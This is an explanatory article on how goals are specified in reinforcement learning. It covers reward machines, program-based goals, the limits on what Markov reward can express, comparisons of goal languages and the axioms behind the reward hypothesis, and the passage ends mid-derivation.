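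Reward machines also serve as a common format, since software can translate goals from several other languages into them. In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues apply "and", "or" and "not" to whole machines of a similar kind. They compare reading such a machine to following a flow chart.

### Goals as programs

A reward machine has a fixed number of memory states, so it can't keep an open-ended count of how many cups the robot has loaded. A program can. A designer might write the chore as:

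```
for each dirty cup:
    once the robot holds the cup
    then the cup is in the dishwasher
score = 5 × cups loaded − steps on the wet floor
```

This version changes the goal as well as its form. The robot now gets credit for each cup, and it may cross the wet floor if the cup is worth it. If the designer wants the floor to be off limits, the program can end the task at the first wet step.

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested whether programs like this can capture goals that people make up. They put participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks and other objects, and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants could explore the room before inventing their game, and could play and revise it afterwards. Of 192 people contacted, 114 finished. The researchers excluded games that broke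 the rules, repeated others, were unclear or were too complicated to model, which left 98.

They translated the games by hand into a programming language they designed for the purpose. Every program has a section on what the player should do and a section on scoring. It can also have instructions for setting up the room and conditions for ending the game. An interpreter, modelled on reward machines, can run a program on a recording of play and calculate the score.

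The programs often reused the same building blocks. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different ones, such as "the player holds an object at some point", ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, and 63 appeared only once. People also drew on common sense about physics. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls.

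Davidson and colleagues then built a system to invent new games, which needed a measure of how human-like a program is. The measure is a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the size of the program and whether its parts refer to one another. To set the weights, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each of the 98 human games, replacing a random part of the program with a newly generated one each time. They then chose weights so that the human games would score higher than the damaged copies.

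To search for new games, Davidson and colleagues divided the possible games into 2,000 types by features such as how many throwing or stacking tasks a game contained. The system started from random game programs and repeatedly altered one or combined parts of two. It kept a new program if it was the first of its type or scored higher than the previous best of that type. The 98 human games fell into only 47 of the 2,000 types.

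Another 100 people rated 30 human-made games, 30 machine-made games of the same types ("matched") and 30 machine-made games of types that no participant had invented ("unmatched"). The raters didn't know which games were which. Each person rated nine games on seven five-point scales, and the final data included 892 evaluations. The table gives the estimated differences on the statistical model's internal scale, so a difference of 1 is not one point on a rating scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

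| Question | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | −0.001 | 1.042* |
| Fun to play | 0.143 | 1.020* |
| Fun to watch | 0.135 | 0.892* |
| Helpful for learning about the room | 0.016 | 0.251 |
| Difficult | −0.200 | −0.194 |
| Creative | 0.228 | 0.489 |
| Human-like | 0.199 | 1.396* |

The system therefore matched people only in the regions of program space that human examples occupied. Elsewhere its games were harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. These unmatched games may be worse than the comparison suggests, because Davidson and colleagues left out the ten that scored lowest on their own measure. The matched games worked differently from the human games when played, so they were not copies. But the raters often disagreed with one another, and 30 games in each group could have been too few to detect a modest difference between human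 and matched games.

The unmatched games often failed because their parts didn't fit together. One combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, and although each part made sense, nothing connected them. The grammar of a goal language guarantees that a combined goal is well formed, as English grammar does for a sentence, but the goal can still be pointless. The measure of human-likeness included features meant to detect this problem. The games got worse when Davidson and colleagues removed those features, and also when the system could no longer combine parts of two programs.

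### What people want from a goal language

In *Goals in RL*, the slides for a talk on how to represent goals, Davidson and Gureckis list four requirements for a good representation. It should allow abstraction, so that a goal can be as general as "act safely" or refer to any ball instead of a particular one. It should also allow goals to extend over time and to be built from parts. Finally, it should be grounded, meaning that an agent can tell from what it observes whether it is achieving the goal.

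Davidson and Gureckis think that the usual representations in reinforcement learning provide grounding at the expense of other properties. An agent can easily compare what it sees with a picture of the desired result, but it is hard to draw a picture of "any ball in any box". Language has the opposite problem, since "act safely" is easy to write but the agent needs some way to tell whether it is doing so. It can also be hard for agents to build goals from parts in language. Davidson and Gureckis cite 2019 work by Hill and colleagues, whose agents could follow commands about new objects but had trouble with new uses of "not".

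They also say that reward functions "compose mathematically, not semantically". Anyone can average the rewards for "cup" and "dirty", but the average doesn't mean "dirty cup". The Boolean task algebra is an exception because taking the lower of two rewards does mean "and", but this requires restricting what the tasks can be.

Davidson and Gureckis favour representations with more structure than a reward function, and programs do well on three of the four criteria. A program combines by default with anything else in its grammar, can describe events in order, and can refer to "any ball" as easily as to a particular one. The fourth criterion, grounding, takes more work because somebody has to write code that checks, for example, whether a ball is in a box. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program.

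### What skill with combined goals implies

If the best behaviours for simple goals don't combine into the best behaviour for a combined goal, an agent that copes with many combined goals must have more than a stock of behaviours. Richens and colleagues prove a result of this kind. Their agents receive a goal as input and choose actions based on it. The goals are expressed in a small part of temporal logic. Each basic goal is to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form sequences, and sequences can be joined with "or".

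One of their examples is a robot that has to clean the kitchen (K) and the living room (L) in either order and then return to its charger (C):

⟨K, L, C⟩ ∨ ⟨L, K, C⟩

The symbol ∨ means "or", and the goal has a depth of 3, the length of its longest sequence. Listing every possible order like this soon becomes unwieldy, since ten rooms would require about 3.6 million sequences. But the aim is a simple set of goals that a capable agent should be able to achieve, and a proof needs only a few of them.

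Richens and colleagues call an agent competent up to depth n if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect one. The theorem says that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities by which the environment changes. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ is the estimate, then:

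|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value at a depth of 101 and within 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. Even a fairly unreliable agent must have an accurate model of its environment if it can handle long enough sequences.

The proof joins two goals with "or" so that the agent has to choose between them. Suppose a drawer sticks and opens on only 70% of pulls. The agent is told to pull the drawer 100 times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. It can't achieve both, and its actions reveal which one it is pursuing. A perfect agent pursues "more than r" when r is 10 and "at most r" when r is 90. It switches when r is about 70, so the switching point shows how often the drawer opens. Repeating this for every state and action produces a complete model of the environment.

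Sequences are essential to this result. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can perfectly achieve goals about the next step without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. Such an agent does not need to learn a world model.

Richens and colleagues ran their experiments in an environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

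Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a model of the world to pursue a wide range of long goals, even if it is trained without an explicit one. This applies to agents that can take on new goals, so a maze robot trained on a single reward need not learn such a model. Their theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, and that every state can be reached from every other. It shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to predict what the environment will do, but the agent might not use that information to plan.

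## What a goal language can and cannot say

A goal language's expressivity is the range of tasks it can convey. To test whether it can express a particular task, we need a description of the task that doesn't depend on the language. If tasks were defined as reward functions, for example, reward could express every task by definition. Abel and colleagues avoid this by separating the task that Alice, the designer, has in mind from the reward that conveys it to Bob, the learning agent. Alice can describe the task to herself in any way she likes, using knowledge of the environment that Bob lacks.

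### Three ways to define a task

A common textbook example in AI is a robot in a grid of four squares by three, with a wall, a fire and a goal. Naming only the best behaviour, reaching the goal as quickly as possible, leaves the failures unranked, although Alice would presumably much rather the robot stood still forever than walked into the fire. Abel and colleagues therefore use three definitions that let her say more:

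- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice divides the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses this task if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower value.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks policies from better to worse, and can leave some pairs unranked. The values must agree with every ranking she gives.
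- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is one particular course of events, with the state and action at each of a fixed number of steps. By ranking trajectories, Alice can say how a goal should be reached. For example, she might accept either reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or reaching a halfway point within twenty.

All the policies here are deterministic, meaning the agent always takes the same action in the same state. The environment is finite, and Alice can't change the discount factor.

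Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that the problem disappears if a task is defined as a single deterministic policy, because some Markov reward function always makes that policy optimal. The designer can give 1 for every action the policy would take and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as an ordering of policies. Learning in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

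### A task that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall at every step, whatever it does. In each room it can mop or vacuum. Its owner wants it to mop one room and vacuum the other, and doesn't mind which is which. Two of the four deterministic policies are acceptable: mopping the kitchen and vacuuming the hall (MV), and vacuuming the kitchen and mopping the hall (VM). Mopping both rooms (MM) and vacuuming both (VV) are not.

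With γ = 0.9, the robot's visits to the kitchen have a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26. Its visits to the hall have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.9³ + …, or about 4.74. The value of a policy is therefore:

V = 5.26 × R(kitchen, tool used there) + 4.74 × R(hall, tool used there)

It follows that:

V(MV) + V(VM) = V(MM) + V(VV)

Both sides contain the same four terms, one for each tool in each room. If the two acceptable policies had a value of 10 each, the left side would be 20. The values of the other two policies would also have to add up to 20, so they couldn't both be below 10. Some attempts show the problem:

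| Reward | MV | VM | MM | VV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for mopping the kitchen, 1 for vacuuming the hall | 10 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 1 for using either tool anywhere | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 for mopping anywhere | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 | 0 |

The reward for vacuuming the hall can't depend on what the robot did in the kitchen. A different discount factor doesn't help, because the equation holds whatever the two weights are. Abel and colleagues add that changing how the robot moves between the rooms doesn't help either.

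Letting the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as both beat the others, doesn't help either, since their sum would still be too large. It does help with other tasks. Suppose the owner objects only to vacuuming both rooms. If the three acceptable policies have to tie, then by the equation VV must tie with them too. If they may differ, the last reward in the table works, because VV gets 0 and the others all get more.

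Abel and colleagues give a second example, a robot in a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Suppose it can start in any square. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal policies, then left and up are both best moves from every square, so a robot that zigzags between them does just as well. In general, it is hard to use reward to express tasks that put very similar policies at opposite ends of the ranking.

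Some failures matter less, and few designers would mind them. If a robot never goes into the cellar, two policies that differ only in what it would do there have the same value, so no reward can separate them.

Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of their three definitions of a task, some environment has tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho later restate the result for acceptable policies as if it held in every finite environment. This is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a designer can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others.

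The result also depends on what counts as a state. If the state recorded which tool the robot used last, the owner could reward a change of tool. Abel and colleagues take the states as given, partly because rewards that depend on the whole history are hard to learn from. The number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

### How to find a reward or show that none exists

Abel and colleagues have an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies and finds a suitable reward function if there is one. It uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, as in the cleaning example. The weights are the policy's expected discounted visits, which measure how often the policy takes each action in each state.

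1. List every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues call these policies the fringe.
2. Calculate the expected discounted visits of the acceptable policies and the fringe.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require the acceptable policies to have equal values, and to beat every fringe policy by at least some margin ε.
4. Make ε as large as possible using linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. If ε is above zero, the resulting rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward function does.

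For the cleaning robot, the fringe consists of MM and VV. The constraints require MV and VM to be equal, and MM and VV each to be lower by at least ε. The sum of MM and VV must then be at least 2ε below the sum of MV and VM. But the two sums are equal, so ε can't be above zero, and the algorithm correctly finds no solution.

With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but the fringe of a single acceptable policy contains only 40. Checking those 40 is enough because changing a policy's action in one state at a time can make it optimal without ever lowering its value. The constraints ensure that the optimal policy is acceptable, so the sequence of changes that leads to it from any unacceptable policy includes a fringe policy. No unacceptable policy can therefore be better than every fringe policy.

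Similar algorithms work for orderings of policies and of trajectories, with a constraint for each ranking Alice gives. All three run in polynomial time, so their running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. But the size of the problem includes Alice's description of the task, and a full ranking of 3.5 billion policies would be too long to write out. If Alice could list every acceptable policy, she would also have little need for Bob to learn one. The algorithms are therefore more useful for testing what reward can express than for writing rewards in practice.

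They also need rewards that can be any number. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether some reward function satisfies Alice's rankings is NP-hard if she may use only a fixed, finite set of values, such as 0 and 1. This means that an efficient method for deciding it would also solve a large class of very difficult puzzles. The proof takes one of these puzzles, which asks whether a set of true-or-false statements can satisfy a list of conditions, and turns it into a reward problem. Each statement gets two end states, one for "true" and one for "false", and Alice's rankings force exactly one of the two to have a reward of 1. Further rankings represent the conditions, so finding suitable rewards amounts to solving the puzzle. When the rewards can take any value, a designer can adjust them gradually and this difficulty doesn't arise.

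### One task in several environments

A designer often wants a goal to work in more than one environment. If there are finitely many environments with the same states and actions, the designer can combine the constraints from all of them and look for one reward function that satisfies every constraint. Abel and colleagues show that such a function may not exist, even when the task is expressible in each environment separately.

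The agent in the proof starts in one of two places at random. It could be a robot that starts in the left or right room of a building and has two buttons, A and B. Its task is to press A in the left room and B in the right room. In one building, A keeps the robot where it is and B moves it to the other room. A robot that does the task there ends up staying in the left room, so a reward of 1 for being on the left and −1 for being on the right expresses the task. In another building, the buttons have the opposite effects, so the same policy keeps the robot in the right room and the rewards have to be swapped.

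Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will be in. This example doesn't quite support that, because it allows rewards to depend only on the state. If rewards could also depend on actions, a reward of 1 for pressing the correct button in each room would work in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but do not prove it.

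Skalse and Abate make a more convincing case with what they call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must avoid places from which it couldn't, such as the far side of a one-way door. In any given maze, a designer can write an ordinary reward that penalises entering each of these places. But the places differ from maze to maze, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function expresses a modal task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. To write the reward for one maze, the designer has to know where the traps are, and people often use a learning agent because nobody has that knowledge.

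Linear temporal logic doesn't help here, because its formulas describe what happens, not what could have happened. Skalse and Abate think these tasks matter for safety. If developers train a robot in a simulation that underestimates some dangers, telling it to stay away from places where an accident could quickly happen should work better than telling it not to have accidents.

### How often reward falls short

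Abel and colleagues tested how common tasks like the cleaning robot's are by generating random tasks in small environments, usually with four states, three actions and two acceptable policies. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran their algorithm on each. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the environment, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

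In nearly every setting, Markov reward could express only some of the tasks, though it could express more when the acceptable policies were allowed to differ in value. In the clearest trend, tasks became harder to express as the acceptable policies became less alike. This fits the cleaning example, where the two acceptable policies differ in every room. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose. Random tasks are also probably a poor guide to the tasks people care about. Someone who picks two policies out of 81 for a reason is likely to pick two with something in common, which a reward might capture.

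Their other experiment used the grid with the fire. The robot slips 35% of the time, moving at right angles to the chosen direction. Abel and colleagues chose two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the robot heads in a safe direction and relies on slipping to make progress. Their algorithm found a reward function for this task. They then trained agents with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. Some agents received this reward, and others received the usual one of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They gave each agent 250 attempts of ten steps and repeated the experiment 50 times.

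With the designed reward, the agents quickly learned one of the two cautious policies. With the usual reward, they came close but settled on slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues scored both groups by how closely they matched the cautious policies, and the designed reward already contained detailed information about those policies, so the result doesn't show that the designed reward is better in general. It does show that a sensible-looking reward can favour behaviour the designer didn't intend, even in a grid of twelve squares.

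### Several aims, and risk

Skalse and Abate look for whole classes of ordinary tasks that reward can't express, including tasks with several aims at once. They prove that a single Markov reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum. Any other rule produces an ordering that no single reward can match, except in special cases where the rule makes no real difference.

Suppose a hospital robot serves two wards. If it spends all its time on one ward, that ward gets 10 units of help and the other gets none. If it divides its time, it loses some time in the corridors and each ward gets 4 units. A manager who judges the robot by the worse-off ward wants it to divide its time. If the robot is instead scored by a weighted sum of the help each ward gets, with weights w and 1 − w, dividing its time scores 4, while the other two policies score 10w and 10(1 − w). One of these is always at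 least 5, so no weighting ranks dividing its time first.

The same theorem applies to strict priorities, where a second aim matters only for breaking ties on the first, and to counting how many targets a policy meets. It also applies to maximising one quantity subject to a limit on another. So in general, no penalty for battery use can reproduce the full ranking of policies that the maze robot's battery limit gives.

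Risk aversion is also hard to express with a Markov reward. Many people would prefer a certain reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a function that flattens out as the amount grows. With a square root, the certain reward is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. For a single gamble, the designer could enter the square roots as the rewards. This stops working when rewards build up over many steps, because the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. Whether a gamble is worth taking then depends on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that total.

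Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way, the totals they give differ only by stretching and shifting the scale. The standard functions for risk aversion change the totals in other ways, so a Markov reward can't express them. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which is nearly always the case in practice. It also assumes that the rankings match for all sequences of states and actions, even those that are impossible in a particular environment. A designer can therefore get around the result in some environments, for example where there is only one route to each state, so that the state determines how much reward the agent has collected. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward wouldn't carry over to another one.

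More than one reward can help. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, returns to the task of using each action in exactly one state. Give the cleaning robot 1 each time it vacuums. The four policies then have these values:

- MM: 0
- MV: 4.74
- VM: 5.26
- VV: 10

The acceptable policies have values in the middle, so the owner can require a value of at least 2 and at most 8. Miura writes this with two rewards. One gives +1 for each use of the tool and must total at least 2, and the other gives −1 for each use and must total at least −8.

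The four policies are like the corners of a square, with the acceptable ones on one diagonal and the unacceptable ones on the other. A single reward with a minimum value corresponds to one straight line, which can't separate the two pairs, but two parallel lines can. Miura proves that enough rewards of this kind can separate any set of deterministic policies from the rest, provided that no acceptable policy has the same expected visits as an unacceptable one. In the worst case, this takes one reward for every unacceptable policy. The method only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, so it doesn't rank one failure as worse than another.

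### Seventeen languages compared

There are many alternatives to Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 goal languages. One language can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for all 289 ordered pairs, counting each language paired with itself. Unlike Abel and colleagues, they included policies that choose actions at random.

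They adapted the task of using each action once and showed that several languages can express it. For the cleaning robot, three of the solutions are:

- **A function of the value.** Give −1 for mopping the kitchen or vacuuming the hall, and +1 for vacuuming the kitchen or mopping the hall. Then take the absolute value of the policy's total.
- **A reward machine.** Remember the last tool, and give 1 whenever the robot uses the other one.
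- **A temporal-logic formula.** After mopping, the next action is vacuuming, and after vacuuming, the next action is mopping.

| Policy | Absolute value | Reward machine | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV | 10 | 9 | True |
| VM | 10 | 9 | True |
| MM | 0.53 | 0 | False |
| VV | 0.53 | 0 | False |

But each of these languages has limits. Subramani and colleagues find that each of five languages can express an ordering that none of the other four can. The five are reward machines, temporal logic, a function applied to the value, average reward per step over an unlimited future, and regularised reward, which adds a term for how the agent spreads its choices among the actions.

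Temporal logic, unlike discounted reward, can express goals whose value jumps after a tiny change in policy. Suppose several robots start in a room, and each has a fixed probability of leaving at each step. A robot with a 0.1% chance takes about 1,000 steps on average, but it is certain to leave eventually. The temporal-logic goal "eventually leave" therefore ranks it equal to a robot that leaves at once, and ranks both above a robot that never leaves. Under discounted reward, with a reward of 1 for leaving and γ = 0.9, a robot with a 10% chance of leaving at each step has a value of 0.53, one with a 0.1% chance has a value of 0.01, and the value approaches zero as the chance does. Any discounted reward that gave the same value to every robot that eventually leaves would also give that value to the robot that never leaves, because a tiny change in a policy can change its value only slightly.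 The same is true of reward machines.

Designers won't always want this ability. The formula has the same fault as the undiscounted maze reward, which gave slow and fast escapes the same return.

Because a temporal-logic formula can only be true or false, it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in an environment without randomness. A Markov reward could rank the maze robot's left corridor above its right corridor and the right corridor above pushing at the wall, but a single formula must give at least two of these the same truth value. Randomness allows finer distinctions, since policies can then differ in how likely they are to satisfy the formula.

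A goal can set a threshold on the probability of success. Suppose a company wants its delivery robot to arrive on time at least half the time and doesn't care about doing better than that. Policies that succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time should rank equally, and all should rank above one that succeeds 30% of the time. A designer can express this by scoring each success 1 and each failure 0, averaging the scores, and then applying a function that turns an average of 0.5 or more into 1 and anything lower into 0.

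No language that scores each trajectory (one course of events) separately and averages the scores can treat a 90% and a 70% chance of success as equally good and a 30% chance as worse. If success scores higher than failure, 90% is better than 70%, and if they score the same, all three chances are equally good. Subramani and colleagues prove this limit for every way of scoring trajectories, so it covers Markov reward, reward machines, temporal logic and average reward. It should also cover programs that score a recording of what the agent did, like the ones Davidson and colleagues used for invented games, if the agent maximises its average score.

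Whether this is a defect is debatable. Subramani and colleagues note that, in environments with finitely many possible trajectories, any preference over probabilities of trajectories that these languages cannot express must break one of the standard axioms of rational choice. They ask whether a more expressive language would add much.

### Choosing among the options

Abel and Ho compare their eleven goal languages by what they can express and how they can be used. One practical advantage a language can have is that it supports dynamic programming, a family of methods that find the best behaviour by working backwards from the values of later states to those of earlier ones.

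| Language | How it states a goal | Dynamic programming | Expressivity compared with Markov reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | A discounted sum of rewards | Yes | Same |
| Average reward | The long-run average per step | Yes | Greater |
| Risk-sensitive | Rewards adjusted for risk | Yes | Greater |
| Distributional | The whole distribution of possible totals | Yes | Same |
| Constrained | One quantity to maximise, with limits on others | Yes | Greater |
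| Lexicographic | Several rewards in strict priority | No | Greater |
| Satisficing | A level that is good enough | Unknown | Greater |
| Blackwell optimal | The best policy for every discount factor close enough to 1 | Yes | Greater |
| First-order logic | Conditions on states | Yes | Same |
| Temporal logic | Conditions on the order of events | Yes | Greater |
| Reward programs | A program that calculates rewards | Varies | Greater |

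"Greater" in this table means that a language can express something Markov reward can't, but the language may not be able to express everything Markov reward can. Average reward is an example. Suppose two paths lead to the same place, where the agent stays forever. A Markov reward can rank the more pleasant path higher, but both paths have the same long-run average because a few early steps don't affect an average over an unlimited future. Subramani and colleagues therefore find that neither language can express everything the other can. The same caution applies to the entry for temporal logic, which cites work on reward machines. Reward machines can express everything Markov reward can, but a plain temporal logic formula can't rank the maze robot's three policies.

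The comparison by Subramani and colleagues covers only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state and ignore what happened earlier. If policies can also depend on history, the proofs that one language can't express another still hold, but some of the proofs that one language can express another fail. For example, a language that ranks policies by their expected visits is among the most expressive in the original comparison. With history-dependent policies, it can no longer express everything a reward machine can, because two policies can make the same visits in a different order.

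Some of the positive results also rely on functions that no computer could use. In one, a designer can reproduce any scoring of trajectories by applying a function to the total Markov reward. The designer chooses rewards so that every possible trajectory has a different total, and the function looks up the score for that total. This requires telling apart totals that differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Another result shows that combinations of several rewards can be very expressive, but they may need a separate reward for every set of state, action and next state, which is 2,000 rewards in an environment with 20 states and five actions.

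Subramani and colleagues didn't measure how hard it is to find good behaviour for goals in each language. They suspect that, in general, nobody can optimise efficiently for goals in the most expressive languages. The most expressive one lists the policies from best to worst, and a designer who could write that list would already have solved the problem. But for narrower languages, Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that handle strict priorities, limits, some kinds of risk aversion and even some modal tasks.

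Both pairs of results matter for systems that learn a goal from people. Subramani and colleagues observe, as do Skalse and Abate, that most methods for this fit a Markov reward to human judgements or behaviour. If the people giving feedback care about the worse-off ward, or about keeping a way back open, a Markov reward can't express their goal, so these methods can't learn it exactly. The closest Markov reward might still be good enough. Skalse and Abate suggest working out how much an agent could lose by using it, but leave that calculation to future work.

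## The assumptions made when a goal is written as reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by "goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives, called reward. The tasks that no Markov reward can express look like counterexamples. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out when the hypothesis is true. They list five conditions on preferences and prove that a matching Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet all five.

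The preferences are over histories, which are finite sequences of the agent's observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. The environment only determines which histories can happen and is not part of the goal. Bowling and colleagues prefer this to defining a goal by the policies it favours, because an agent whose goal is already a policy has nothing left to work out. They then rank policies by the histories those policies produce. Two policies that produce the same histories must therefore rank equally, as with the robot that never goes into the cellar.

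### Four conditions from expected utility theory

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern expected utility theory. If someone's preferences meet them, we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It rules out having no view on how they compare. Making one option slightly better helps distinguish this from indifference. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee would choose the tea if it came with a free biscuit, but someone torn between moving to the coast and staying near their parents would probably still be torn if the house on the coast became £50 cheaper.

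Transitivity rules out circular preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A corrupt dean offers C in place of A for $20, then B in place of C for another $20, then A in place of B for $20 more. The professor accepts each swap as an improvement and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

Independence is the condition that a possibility common to two plans shouldn't affect the choice between them. Suppose you prefer the cinema to bowling, but a friend may call for help moving house, in which case you will do neither. You should still plan on the cinema, however likely the call is. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the condition by imagining that the outcome is already settled but you haven't seen it. If the friend is going to call, your plan makes no difference,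 and if not, you prefer the cinema.

Most people would rather go to a concert than stay at home, and would much rather stay at home than be run over. The continuity assumption requires that some chance of being run over on the way would make going out exactly as good as staying in. People seem to accept this when they cross busy roads for an evening out.

### The condition that makes rewards add up

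These four conditions give each whole history a utility, but writing the goal as reward requires dividing that utility among the steps. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, makes this possible. It applies when a step t can be followed by either of two continuations, A and B. Putting t in front of both may weaken the preference between them but cannot reverse it. The strength of the preference is multiplied by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which must be the same for every pair of continuations.

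The condition allows a long train journey to leave a traveller too tired to care much whether the hotel overlooks the sea or the car park. It doesn't allow someone to want curry for dinner after pizza for lunch, but pizza for dinner after curry for lunch.

Preferences don't come with numbers attached, so Bowling and colleagues express the factor through gambles. The person must be indifferent between the two sides of this formula, where the fractions are probabilities and t·A means step t followed by A:

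1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

If γ(t) is 1, all the probabilities are one half. The first gamble gives the traveller an even chance of taking the train and getting the sea view, or getting the car park without the train. The second gives an even chance of taking the train and getting the car park, or getting the sea view without the train. Both gambles give the same chances of the train and of each hotel, so the traveller shouldn't mind which hotel the train leads to.

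To get from here to rewards, replace A with any history h and B with the empty history, in which nothing happens and whose utility is 0. Working out the average utility of both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

- t is one step, consisting of what the agent observes and the action it takes.
- h is the history that follows, and t·h is the two joined together.
- u is the utility of a history.
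- r(t) is the reward for the step, which equals the utility of that step on its own.
- γ(t) is the discount that the step applies to everything after it.

The maze robot's penalty of −1 per step, with a discount of 0.9, fits this pattern. The last step in the left corridor is worth −1, the last two are worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, and all three are worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71, as before.

The preferences determine the discount, so the designer no longer picks it for convenience. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, and a discount of 1 gives a plain total. A discount of 0 means that nothing after the step counts, as at the end of a game. Bowling and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds the rewards and discounts from stated comparisons and break-even odds. To find the discount for a step, it compares taking the step twice with taking it once. If taking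 it twice is worth 1.9 times as much, the discount is 0.9.

Two earlier sets of conditions led up to this one. In 2019, Silviu Pitis added three conditions to the original four and argued that a single fixed discount can't capture every rational preference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh added a condition they call memorylessness, which requires that the past not affect how an agent ranks possible futures. It yields nearly the same equation, with a multiplier m(t) in place of γ(t). The multiplier can be more than 1, so a step can increase the weight of what follows as well as reduce it. A stricter condition, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1 and gives a plain sum of rewards.

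### A goal that breaks the fifth condition

Suppose a robot chooses left or right, and then chooses again. Its designer doesn't mind which way it goes first but wants it to repeat its first choice. If the robot starts by going left, the equation gives:

u(left·left) = r(left) + γ(left)u(left)

u(left·right) = r(left) + γ(left)u(right)

The two lines differ only in the last term, so preferring left after left requires u(left) > u(right). If the robot starts by going right, the same calculation gives u(right) > u(left). No choice of rewards and discounts can satisfy both inequalities. The cleaning robot that had to use each tool in one room breaks the condition in the same way.

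The conflict disappears if the robot can see a record of its first choice. Suppose a lamp at the second junction shows green if the robot went left and red if it went right. Going left under a green lamp and going left under a red lamp are now different steps, so they can have different rewards. The designer gives a reward of 1 for going left under green or right under red, and 0 for everything else.

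The lamp doubles the number of situations the robot can face at the second junction, and a record of ten such choices would multiply that number by 1,024. An agent that learns a separate value for each situation then needs far more practice. The designer also has to know in advance which part of the past matters. The reward now depends on the lamp and not directly on the first choice, so a robot that could change the lamp's colour could earn the reward without repeating that choice.

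Some forms of caution raise the same difficulty. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of either 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5. Choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1. An agent that dislikes variation enough will choose the opposite, so it has to know what it received first.

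### Unlimited memory and the designer's view

A reward that can depend on the entire history avoids these conflicts. Let the reward for a step be whatever that step adds to the utility of the history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

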